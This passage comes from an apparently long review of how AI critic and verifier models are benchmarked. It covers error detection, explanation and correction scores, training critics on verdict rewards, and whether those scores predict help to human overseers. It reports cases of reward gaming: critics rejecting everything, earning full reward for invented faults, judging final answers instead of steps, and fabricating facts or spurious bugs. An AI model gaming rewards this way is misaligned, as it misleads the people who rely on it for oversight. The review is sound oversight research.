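| Critic | First errors located | Reason right, according to experts | Reason right, according to GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 823 | 677 (82%) | 732 |
| Claude 2 | 331 | 185 (56%) | 224 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned for the task | 327 | 99 (30%) | 139 |
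| GPT-3.5 | 179 | 73 (41%) | 73 |

Claude 2 and the fine-tuned Llama 2 located almost the same number of errors, but Claude 2 explained nearly twice as many correctly. A benchmark that scores only whether a model identifies the step containing the error, as ProcessBench does, would give them similar scores.

Automatic grading of explanations adds a source of error. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the experts on 82% of the explanations and was too lenient overall. The leniency affected critics unequally, raising the count of explanations accepted as correct by 8% for GPT-4 and by 40% for the fine-tuned Llama. The combined scores hardly changed, because the explanation is only one of their three terms.

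A less obvious problem is that 80% of the MR-Score's weight goes to performance on flawed solutions alone. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, rejected 98.5% of the flawed solutions but approved only 11.3% of the sound ones. Its MR-Score was still 22.9, above the 20.9 of Qwen1.5-72B, which approved 83.7% of the sound solutions and rejected 57.1% of the flawed ones. Phi-3 found and explained more real errors, but the published rates imply that only about one in ten of its objections identified the right step and reason, compared with nearly one in five for Qwen. Someone who had to read every objection might well prefer Qwen.

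Zeng and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models as widely as possible while allowing for the difficulty of each task. Wide separation makes a leaderboard easier to read, but it is no reason to think that an overseer would weight the parts of the score the same way.

### Scores that apply only after detection

Reporting the parts separately avoids having to choose weights, but the scores then need careful reading. *RPCBench* contains 4,623 requests for recommendations, each with a planted fault. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the available data don't include type size. Three judge models decide whether the tested model noticed the fault. They also score how well it located the cause and handled the problem, for instance by asking for clarification. These two scores are averaged only over the faults that the tested model noticed.

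GPT-5.5 noticed 59.6% of the faults. On those, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for location and 0.83 for handling. The composite multiplies the detection rate by the harmonic mean of the other two:

0.596 × (2 × 0.917 × 0.826) / (0.917 + 0.826) = 0.518

Someone who saw only the 0.92 would think that GPT-5.5 is excellent at diagnosing faulty requests, when it missed two in five of them. (As on MMPCBench, nobody had told the model to look for faults, so it might notice more if asked.)

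Conditional scores also compare models on different items. Suppose critic X notices 30 of 100 faults, all of them easy, and locates every one. Critic Y notices and locates the same 30, but also notices 30 harder ones and locates half of those. X has a location score of 1.0 and Y only 0.75, although Y located all the faults X did and 15 more. Multiplying each score by the critic's detection rate ranks them correctly, with 0.30 for X and 0.45 for Y. A conditional score should therefore always appear next to the detection rate.

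The composite covers only faulty requests, so it can't penalise needless objections. It also leaves out whether the response invents evidence, which *RPCBench* reports separately. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have nearly the same composite score (0.518 and 0.509), but Claude fabricated facts in 13.2% of its responses and GPT-5.5 in 3.9%. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two models that wrote the requests, which may have made their faults easier or harder for it to notice.

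### Checking the claims one at a time

A step number and a single mark for the reason suit a solution with one decisive error. A critique of an essay or a summary may make many points, some right and some wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, split each critique into its smallest separate claims. Their method, MetaCritique, then computes

precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

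recall = reference claims that the critique also makes / all claims in the reference critique

and takes the harmonic mean of the two. GPT-4 does nearly all the work. It writes a reference answer and a reference critique, splits the critiques into claims and judges each claim. On 100 flawed answers, its judgements were right 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as a postgraduate student's.

MetaCritique's precision doesn't penalize a critic for finding a real fault that the reference list omits, because it counts any true claim as correct. But it gives trivial claims the same weight as important ones. Critique B of the coin solution makes roughly six claims, and only the claim that the solution is incorrect is true, so its precision is about 17%. Adding six obvious facts, such as that TTT contains no heads, would raise B's precision to 7/12, or 58%, even though B would still direct the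 reader to the wrong part of the solution.

Recall does depend on the reference, so it is affected by how GPT-4 writes critiques. Critiques by human annotators had the highest precision of any group (83.2%), but their overall score was 64.0, below GPT-3.5 (68.7) and a small judge model called AUTO-J (71.1). The human critiques contained 3.3 claims on average, compared with 7.0 in GPT-4's references. The annotators may have missed important points, or they may have lost marks for leaving out unimportant ones, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

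Sun and colleagues compared their method's scores with human scores. For critiques written by models, the rank correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.38 when GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7. But the human scorers worked from GPT-4's reference critiques and lists of claims, so the correlation supports the marking of individual claims and not the choice of what a good critique should contain. Other raters did judge the reference critiques directly and gave them 6.56 out of 7. Sun and colleagues also warn that recall doesn't suit creative tasks, where many different critiques may be equally good.

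Hu and colleagues instead have the critic write its claims separately. Their system, VERA, audits explanations of software bugs. The critic fills in a record with four blocks: the variables involved, how each operation changes the state of the memory, which types of bug those changes amount to, and the verdict. Memory can be unassigned, allocated or freed, so a use-after-free appears as an access to memory in the freed state.

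In the cache example, the record repeats the false claim about the removal and omits the later lines that free the memory and then read it. These mistakes are easy to miss in ordinary prose, and a judge model that read the same code relied on the same outdated comment. VERA compares the record with the code and flags both the missing operations and the false assumption. It checks for eight kinds of failure, mostly with fixed rules, and calls a language model only for questions that need interpretation. According to Hu and colleagues, it exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that a judge model misses when reading free text.

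The fixed format also allows mutation testing, in which software plants a known error in a record to see whether a judge catches it. Researchers can then estimate the judge's precision and recall without paying people to label explanations. But judges, like critics, may find planted errors easier to catch than natural ones.

VERA needs no answer key, because it checks only whether a record fits the code and is internally consistent. This is useful when nobody knows yet whether the code has a bug. But a record can pass every check and still be wrong, for example if it traces one variable faithfully while the bug lies in another that it never mentions. Passing is therefore weaker evidence than a witness, which proves a fault. A critic may also understand the bug but fill in the form badly, in which case its score partly measures form-filling. The design also works only for faults that people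 can describe as sequences of states, which excludes the misreading in the coin solution.

### Scoring the correction

All these methods need somebody, or some program, to judge an explanation. A correction is easier to grade when the problem has a single answer. Lin and colleagues score corrections separately from critiques, but in RealCritic, Tang and colleagues use the correction to measure the critique. Their argument is that a good critique should lead to a better solution. The critic writes its critique and the corrected solution in one reply. Over N items,

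score = (number of corrected solutions whose final answer is right) / N

Half of the solutions in the main test are correct. If a critic preserves a fraction h of the correct answers and fixes a fraction f of the wrong ones, it scores (h + f) / 2. A critic that approves every solution and copies the given answer has h = 1 and f = 0, so it scores 50% without finding any errors.

Some models did worse than copying. GPT-4o scored 30.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or about 58 of 190 items. Since at most 58 of the 95 initially right solutions stayed right, GPT-4o must have made at least 37 of them wrong or left them without a usable answer. Its average over all eight datasets was 55.1%, only 5 points better than copying, so a reader who assumed a baseline of zero would badly overrate it.

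Tang and colleagues also tested three models on wrong solutions only, where copying the given answer gets no credit. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of the solutions to GSM8K problems and 18.7% of those to olympiad problems. When it solved the questions in the main test directly, it got 93.4% and 31.1% right. A critic can't produce the right answer to a problem that is too hard for it, even if it locates the error in a solution exactly, so its correction score falls with its solving ability even if its critiques are just as good.

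The opposite risk is that the model writes a fresh solution and ignores its own critique. Tang and colleagues wrote a prompt for a checking model to detect whether the critic solved the problem before criticising the solution, or named an error and then avoided fixing it. They left this check out of the regular procedure after experts reviewed a sample of 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required format. That result is reassuring about format, but it doesn't rule out re-solving. It also doesn't show that the critique was necessary, because the same model writes both the critique and the correction.

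In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that they couldn't rely on corrections alone to select useful critiques for training. A small model criticises a larger model's answer, and the larger model revises it. Their first filter checks whether the revised answer is right. They added a second to check whether the critique is relevant and useful as guidance, because a correct revision may follow a critique that is vague, beside the point or not responsible for the improvement.

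Their own results suggest how much a second try alone can help. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Phi-4 succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 77.8% of the prompts, and critiques and revisions raised the figure to 90.8%. The researchers then replaced the critiques, where they could, with one that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one. Phi-4 still reached 88.0%, so most of the gain may come from having a second try. On GPQA, the normal critiques raised the figure from 83.8% to 90.4%, but with the bad ones it was only 83.3%, so the content of the critiques clearly mattered there. A benchmark could separate the effect of a second try from the effect of the critique's content by adding a control in which the model revises its answer without any critique.

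### Finding errors and fixing them

Finding errors and fixing them don't always go together, so it matters which one a benchmark scores. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two separately. They collected 2,186 worked answers by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, with the first mistake, if any, marked. The mistakes were unambiguous, and on the four tasks with human labels, people without special expertise agreed on them almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake or correctly reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time.

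Tyen and colleagues tested correction by telling PaLM 2 where its mistake was. The model then corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with between 5% and 22% when given a random location. The researchers concluded that finding the mistake was the main obstacle.

Their "correction" was a modest skill, though, because PaLM 2 didn't have to say what was wrong with the step. The procedure discarded the step, had the model generate up to eight replacements until one differed from the original, and let it continue from there. On every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the exact location of the error.

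Newer models are much better at finding these mistakes. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the same test to several reasoning models. They compared OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4's results from a prompt that shows the whole answer at once. Tyen and colleagues had also tried checking each step in turn, which often helped GPT-4, so the middle column gives its best result:

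| Task | GPT-4, whole answer at once | GPT-4, best of three prompts | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Closing brackets in order | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

The improvement is real on four of the tasks but negligible on the first, where GPT-4 had already scored nearly as high with a better prompt. The test items have been public since 2023, so contamination may account for some of the improvement. Models released since o3 probably score higher still.

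von Recum and colleagues also interrupted nine open reasoning models in the middle of their own work and inserted a wrong step or an invented fact. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". So reasoning models can now recover from errors that nobody points out to them. But the researchers used only problems that every model had solved before, and a model can recover by solving the problem again without ever identifying the bad step.

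The title of the 2023 paper is thus out of date for short puzzles with clear-cut mistakes, but this conclusion does not extend to harder work. GPT-5.5-xhigh, a far stronger model than o3, still approved more than a quarter of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench.

### Accuracy, completeness and a usable fix

Even a score for every part leaves open how much each part matters. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* offers some evidence from an experiment that damaged good critiques in one way at a time. Trained annotators had criticised machine-written video captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then made three altered versions of their critiques. In the first, it replaced a correct point with a false one, for instance by changing "the man is wearing black, not white" to "blue, not white". In the second, it deleted a necessary correction. In the third, it kept the objection but removed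 the fix, leaving "the man is not wearing white". The researchers trained a model on each version and tested it on three tasks:

| Critiques used in training | Writing captions (BLEU-4) | Scoring the better caption higher | Writing critiques (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Correction deleted | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Point made false | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

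BLEU-4 measures overlap in wording with a reference text. Every kind of damage lowered every score, and false points lowered them the most. With false points, the model did slightly worse than chance at picking the better of two captions.

The order of the three is less certain than it looks. Replacing a true point with a false one also removes the true one, so the "inaccurate" critiques were incomplete as well. The last column is partly circular, because a model that learns from critiques without fixes will share fewer words with references that contain fixes. The experiment also measured how well a model learns from critiques, and a missing fix may matter more or less to a person reading a critique than to a model learning from it.

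Still, the results are evidence against any benchmark that scores just one of these qualities. None of the three kinds of damage changes a critique's verdict that the caption is wrong, so scoring only the verdict would not detect them.

### The coin critiques under four rules

The table below applies four rules to critiques A to D of the coin solution. The verdict rule checks only whether the critique calls the solution "correct" or "incorrect". The location rule requires the critique to identify the faulty sentence, which states which outcomes to count. The explanation rule follows Zeng and colleagues and requires the right verdict, location and reason. The correction rule follows Tang and colleagues and scores only the final answer, which remains 7/8 for D.

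Critique C gets full marks for its correction, although it identifies no error. Scoring by precision over claims would also put C level with A, since everything in C is true. The location and explanation rules give the same results for these four critiques, but would give different results for one that flagged the right sentence for a wrong reason, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the gift bags. D gets no marks, but the same uncritical approval of an error-free solution would get full marks for its verdict, location and correction.

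| Critique | Verdict | Location | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds the misreading and corrects it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: blames the count for one head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: gives only the right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D: approves the solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

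## What happens when critics are trained on verdict scores

In reinforcement learning, a critic writes several critiques of the same work, each critique receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Under the verdict rule, critiques A, B and C of the coin solution all score 1. If such scores serve as rewards, training does not favor A over B.

A verdict score can be adequate for comparing untrained critics but become inadequate once critics are trained on it. On VerifierBench, ranking models by verdicts gave nearly the same order as ranking them by a score that also counted reasons, probably because more capable models tend to do better at both. Training can break that link because it reinforces anything that raises the verdict score, including habits that don't improve the reasons. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment on a similar problem,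 in which Gao and colleagues optimised answers against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score kept rising while the answers' true quality peaked and then fell.

Whether guessing raises a critic's verdict score depends partly on the share of flawed items in the training data. Suppose a share f of all items is flawed, and a critic finds the error in a share k of those but sees nothing definite in any other item. If it objects to everything instead of only where it found an error, its score rises by f × (1 − k) from the flawed items it missed and falls by 1 − f from the sound ones. With 75% flawed items, objecting to everything raises the score of any critic that finds fewer than two thirds of the errors, but with 50% it never raises the score.

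In *Critique to Verify*, about 75% of the first training items were flawed, and the critic soon called nearly everything incorrect. Training on equal numbers of sound and flawed items solved the problem.

Even when the data are balanced, a critic can be rewarded for relying on superficial clues. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found such clues in the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts. They wrote a rule that approves a proof if it contains a dividing line of three hyphens and its problem does not contain the word "triangle", and rejects all others. The rule judged 65% of the test proofs correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs often used dividing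 lines.

### Full reward for an invented fault

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic of mathematical proofs and then tried to stop it from inventing faults. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The critic wrote an analysis and predicted the score. If its output had the right format, its reward was

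R_score = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Take the earlier proof that n² is even if and only if n is even, with its slip corrected. It shows that n² is even whenever n is, but never proves the converse. Suppose an expert gives it 0. Here are three invented critiques, with the reward each would earn:

| Critique | Predicted score | R_score | Quality of analysis | R_score × quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
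| The converse is missing, so half of the claim is unproved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 is wrong, because only multiples of 4 have the form 2k | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The converse is missing, but this is a minor omission | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second critique describes a fault that doesn't exist, yet receives full reward. The third identifies the real fault but receives only half as much because it gets its severity wrong. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability.

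Their remedy was meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the predicted score. They first trained a critic on R_score alone. Experts then rated its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. Finally, they continued training the critic, using the product in the table's last column as the reward and the meta-verifier's rating as the quality term.

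The meta-verifier was trained on the same kind of reward as the first critic, so it could also invent problems and still receive the maximum reward. This matters less for the meta-verifier, because only its rating, not its explanation, affects the critic's reward. Shao and colleagues also argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same, so a benchmark that measured only verdicts would have shown no improvement.

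However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the gain may reflect analyses that suit this grader. Blind ratings by experts would be much stronger evidence, but the paper reports none for the two versions. The starting value of 0.85 suggests that training on scores alone hadn't filled the analyses with invented faults, although the average includes analyses of sound proofs, which a critic can simply approve.

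### Other ways to reward reasons

Kong and colleagues also trained a critic with a reward for its reasons, but they gave their grading model experts' annotations of each proof. This makes invented faults easier to catch, but it required about 2,000 expert annotations. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, so the team added about 1,200 repaired ones to keep the critic from rejecting too often. The final system runs the critic eight times and accepts a proof only if every run accepts it. Its main result, an F1 of 82.1, measures only verdicts, so it doesn't show how much the reasons improved.

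For images, a formula can replace the grading model. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained critics to judge whether an image matches its description. One version explained each mismatch in words, and a language model compared the explanation with a reference. The other drew a box around the faulty region, and a formula measured its overlap with the correct box. Both versions improved about equally at judging images. The formula took less compute and left no grading model for the critic to exploit, but a box shows where the fault is without explaining it.

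The same study found that training verdicts and locations as separate tasks worked better than combining them under one reward. The combined reward gave a critic nothing for a good location unless its verdict was also right, so a weak critic got little practice at locating faults. Multiplying the rewards, as DeepSeek does, has a similar drawback, because a badly wrong score cancels the reward for a good analysis.

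### Step checkers that judge the answer

A process reward model scores each step of a solution for correctness, usually without explanation. Developers often evaluate such models by best-of-N selection. A solver writes N solutions, the reward model picks the one with the best step scores, and the developers count how often its final answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that optimising for this result leads reward models to judge the final answer instead of each step.

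In one study, checkers were trained on three kinds of labels for the steps of a solution. The cheapest method had a model continue the solution from each step eight times and labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. The second method used a language model's judgements of each step, and the third used people's.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers selected from eight solutions | F1 on ProcessBench |
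|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers of continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgements | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human judgements | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the checkers in opposite orders. But the selection scores differ by only one point, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three checkers. The results are therefore weak evidence that better selection comes with worse checking, but much better evidence that checkers with similar selection scores can differ greatly in their ability to find errors.

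The paper also compares two versions of the same base model, one trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with labels derived from final answers, and the other on human labels. They selected right answers at similar rates, 64.3% and 64.9%. But on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, the first version found the error in 3.8% of cases on average and the second in 38.2%.

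Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score, since that step largely determines how the whole solution ranks. Four existing checkers gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. This fits their account that checkers drift towards judging answers. However, they didn't measure the same checkers before and after developers optimised them for selection, and the last step is sometimes the worst one.

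Training can serve both goals. When the team kept only training examples for which the continuations and the language model gave the same error location, their new 7-billion-parameter checker scored 67.6% on selection and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

This improved checker still approves too many wrong steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested it on PRMBench, another set of labelled steps. It accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the right ones. They attribute such results partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human labels, only 14.2% of the solutions are entirely correct, but 73.1% of the steps are correct. A checker that learns to label each step separately can therefore do well by approving most of them.

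The PRISM method instead trains the checker to score a right step above a wrong one that follows the same opening. It also uses later steps from the same solution as wrong examples, since a true statement can be unjustified if it comes too early. PRISM cut the share of wrong steps the checker accepted to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected to 12.7%.

On these figures, the checker seems only to have become stricter. Its sensitivity, by the measure introduced earlier, was about 1.21 both before and after. But Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across a range of thresholds, so PRISM may have improved the checker more than this one comparison suggests.

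Strictness can still be valuable when a checker guides training or selection. If 20% of a solver's solutions are correct and the checker accepts all of those and half of the wrong ones, only a third of the accepted solutions are correct, however many the solver writes. Rejecting some correct solutions mostly means the solver has to produce more. With PRISM as the reward, a small model's score on GSM8K rose from 31.2% to 42.5%, though its scores on two harder tests fell slightly.

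### Whether the critiques got better

Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus, then tested it on 204 proofs from recent competitions and on solutions to 19 hard problems with short answers. Half of the solutions to each of the 19 problems, and half of those written by each model, had the right final answer, so recognising a model's style or a type of problem wouldn't help the critic judge them.

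| Critic | Approved proofs that were right | Right proofs approved | Approved answers that were right | Right answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained on verdicts | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Untrained, with a stricter prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Judging by the figures, the trained critic approved about three quarters fewer wrong proofs while still approving nearly all the right ones. On the short-answer problems, it approved far fewer solutions, both right and wrong, and the share of its approvals that were right barely changed. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training mostly taught the critic to notice missing justifications and set a better threshold for approval, not to reason better about the mathematics.

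The last row supports this interpretation. A prompt that demanded rigorous justification for every step had much the same effect as the training. But the test on final answers is imperfect, because a strict critic may be right to reject a solution that reaches the correct answer with a gap in its reasoning. The study also didn't grade the text of the critiques, so the explanations may have improved.

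*Critique to Verify* reports better results from training on verdicts, but it doesn't test the explanations either. Its critics were first trained to imitate critiques by a model that could see the right solution, then rewarded for correct verdicts. When the smaller critic's verdicts were used to help choose among 16 answers, this second stage raised accuracy from 55.5% to 58.2%. With the larger critic, accuracy rose only from 62.2% to 63.0%.

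The team checked two samples of 30 critiques each from the first stage, all with correct verdicts. People judged the content accurate in 80.0% of one sample and 76.7% of the other. Nobody repeated this check after the second stage, so we don't know whether training on verdicts made the explanations better or worse.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepCritic* that existing critics are superficial and tend to repeat a step's reasoning instead of testing it. To address this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,500 long critiques, each of which checked its own first assessment. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for identifying the first faulty step, or for approving a solution that had none. Average F1 over six test sets rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after fine-tuning and to 67.1 after reinforcement learning.

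However, the critique in the paper's showcase example has a faulty explanation. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. If the first integer is x, the sum is 4x + 12, which the solution sets equal to y². Its next step claims that 4 has to divide both y − 2 and y + 2, which Yang and colleagues mark as an error. The untrained model repeated this step and approved it. DeepCritic rejected it after a long analysis, concluding that y only has to be even.

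That conclusion is wrong. If y = 4, the four integers are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which aren't even. x must be even, so y − 2 and y + 2 do both have to be divisible by 4, as they are in the right answer, 36, where y = 6. The solution's only fault at this step is not justifying the claim. The critique is long and names the step marked as wrong, so it would earn full reward, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it.

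The best evidence that DeepCritic's critiques are useful comes from revisions. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 77.0% of 500 mathematics problems. After it revised the solutions that a critic had rejected, its accuracy was 82.0% with DeepCritic and 76.2% with the untrained critic. But DeepCritic was also better at choosing which solutions to reject, and this alone could explain much of the gain. The comparison also combines both stages of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

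### A direct test of the explanations

Researchers could test whether training on verdicts improves explanations by giving a critic the same new set of flawed work before and after that training. Experts who didn't know which version wrote each critique would then check the reasons. The main result should be the share of all flawed items for which the critic identifies the real fault, reported alongside its rate of invented faults. Scores that apply only after detection, such as the share of correct rejections with good reasons, could fall even if the critic explained more faults than before.

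None of these studies makes the full comparison. DeepCritic's results are fairly strong evidence that rewarding critics for locating errors makes them better at locating errors. The evidence that rewarding verdicts alone improves explanations is weak, because the gains in verdicts, answer selection and revision all have other plausible causes.

An easier test would compare how many solutions a solver fixes after reading the full critique with how many it fixes after reading only the verdict. If the numbers were equal, the explanations would not have helped that solver.

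## Whether benchmark scores predict help to human overseers

A solver that reads a critique can stand in for an overseer, but developers want critics mainly to help people. Uplift measures that help directly, as the overseer's accuracy with the critic minus their accuracy without it. If people correctly judge 70% of a mixed set of sound and flawed work on their own and 78% with a critic, the uplift is 8 percentage points.

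### The test that predictive validity requires

If one critic scores high on a benchmark and helps human overseers a lot, that is only weak evidence that the benchmark predicts help, because low-scoring critics might help just as much. Testing the prediction requires measuring many critics' benchmark scores and how much each critic helps overseers, then computing the correlation between the two. It also requires each critic's exam score in the subject, because the critics' ability to solve the problems themselves might explain the whole correlation. No study appears to have run this test with human overseers.

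Cost is a likely reason, because estimating the correlation between benchmark scores and help to overseers precisely requires testing many critics. With ten critics, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 critics, the interval would still be about 0.31 to 0.79.

Each uplift is noisy too. Suppose people judge 200 items with each critic and are right about 70% of the time. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the critics' true uplifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, this noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.67. (One unaided group can serve as the comparison for every critic, so its own error shifts all the uplifts equally and does no harm.)

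Thirty critics would require 6,000 assisted judgements. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about 50 minutes per example, and at that pace the judgements would take about 5,000 hours.

### How a lower-scoring critic can help more

A benchmark counts every error a critic catches, but an overseer benefits only from the ones they would have missed. Suppose an overseer working alone catches 60 of 100 flawed items. Critic X catches 75, including 20 that the overseer missed. Critic Y catches 60, including 30 that the overseer missed. If the overseer accepts 90% of the correct objections on those missed items, X adds 18 catches and Y adds 27.

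False alarms reduce these gains. Add 100 sound items, of which the overseer alone approves 90. X wrongly objects to 10 of those 90 and Y to 30, and neither objects to the other 10. On verdicts alone, X has a Balanced F1 of 82 and Y only 65. The net gain in correct judgements depends on how many of the false objections the overseer believes:

| Share of false objections believed | Net gain with X | Net gain with Y |
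|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 − 2 = 16 | 27 − 6 = 21 |
| 40% | 18 − 4 = 14 | 27 − 12 = 15 |
| 60% | 18 − 6 = 12 | 27 − 18 = 9 |

In the first row, the uplift over 200 items is 8 points for X and 10.5 points for Y. The critic with the much lower benchmark score helps a sceptical overseer more than the other critic does, but helps a gullible overseer less.

The share of flawed work matters as well. With 100 flawed items and 900 sound ones, an overseer who believes 40% of false objections would gain 18 correct judgements from X and lose 36. With Y, the overseer would gain 27 and lose 108, so both critics would make the overseer less accurate. But accuracy weights both mistakes equally, so the critics might still be worth using if a missed flaw does far more harm than a needless rejection.

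So far, the example assumes that the overseer keeps all their own objections. In practice, people may drop an objection when the critic approves the work. X approves 25 flawed items, 5 of which the overseer would have caught alone. Y approves 40, including 30 that the overseer would have caught. If the overseer drops half of these objections, X's gain on flawed work falls from 18 to 15.5, and Y's from 27 to 12. Because Y catches different flaws from the overseer, its objections help more, but its approvals also cause the overseer to drop more correct objections.

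Benchmark makers could measure part of this without testing every critic with people. They could collect one round of unaided human judgements to identify the items that people miss, then report the share of those items that each critic catches, which is 50% for X and 75% for Y. CRBugBench comes close with its separate score for bugs that human reviewers had let through. Such a score still doesn't measure whether people would believe the critic.

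### Early experiments with people and critics

Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In a typical example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. The reader can confirm this from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

In the assisted condition, people saw up to eight critiques by the model, ranked by its own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt or edit them. To test whether the extra objections were right, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in a summary and record it. People found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

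The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. The valid share barely changed, from 73% without the critic to 71% with it, while the number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Invalid objections must therefore have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. An overseer who acted on every objection would have made more needless changes as well as more useful ones.

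The effect is harder to interpret for ordinary model-written summaries. People criticised 54% of these summaries when working alone and 78% when using the critic, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had an independent record of which summaries were flawed, so some of the extra criticism may have been mistaken.

The critic helped even though people rated its critiques as substantially less helpful than human-written ones. This supports the reasoning behind the example of X and Y, since an assistant can be worse than the overseer overall and still notice things the overseer missed. The study can't show whether scores correlate with uplift, though, because everyone in the assisted condition had the same critic. People rated larger models' critiques as more helpful, but Saunders and colleagues didn't measure how much each of those models improved people's work.

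McAleese and colleagues compared how well people, critic models and teams of the two critiqued code. In a team, a contractor started with the model's comments and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. On naturally occurring bugs, the teams' critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those by people alone, and about as comprehensive as those by models alone.

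Contractors working alone reported the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, the critic alone reported the most, and teams of contractors and the critic fell in between. The contractors therefore removed only some of the critic's false claims. Teams found more real faults than contractors did alone, but they also reported more false ones.

The researchers could also adjust how many problems the critic reported. A search procedure generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest total of predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced critiques with more real problems and more spurious ones. Teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than the critic did at any given rate of spurious claims. But McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would help raters most. A benchmark could rank the settings by its own formula, but there would be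 no evidence that the higher-ranked settings help overseers more.

In another experiment, they ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer alongside the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers.

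The 18-point difference doesn't measure how much the critic helped reviewers. The 24% covers only answers the critic objected to, which probably had more faults to begin with. Without an answer key, it's also unclear how many reviewers were right to change the rating.

McAleese and colleagues describe a more ambitious way to measure outcomes, by training one model on ratings from people who had a critic and another on ratings from people who did not, then comparing the two models' code. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but they warned that a critic might remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones.

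### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies give evidence on parts of the calculation for X and Y, such as how often an AI reviewer notices something new and how people respond to its mistakes.

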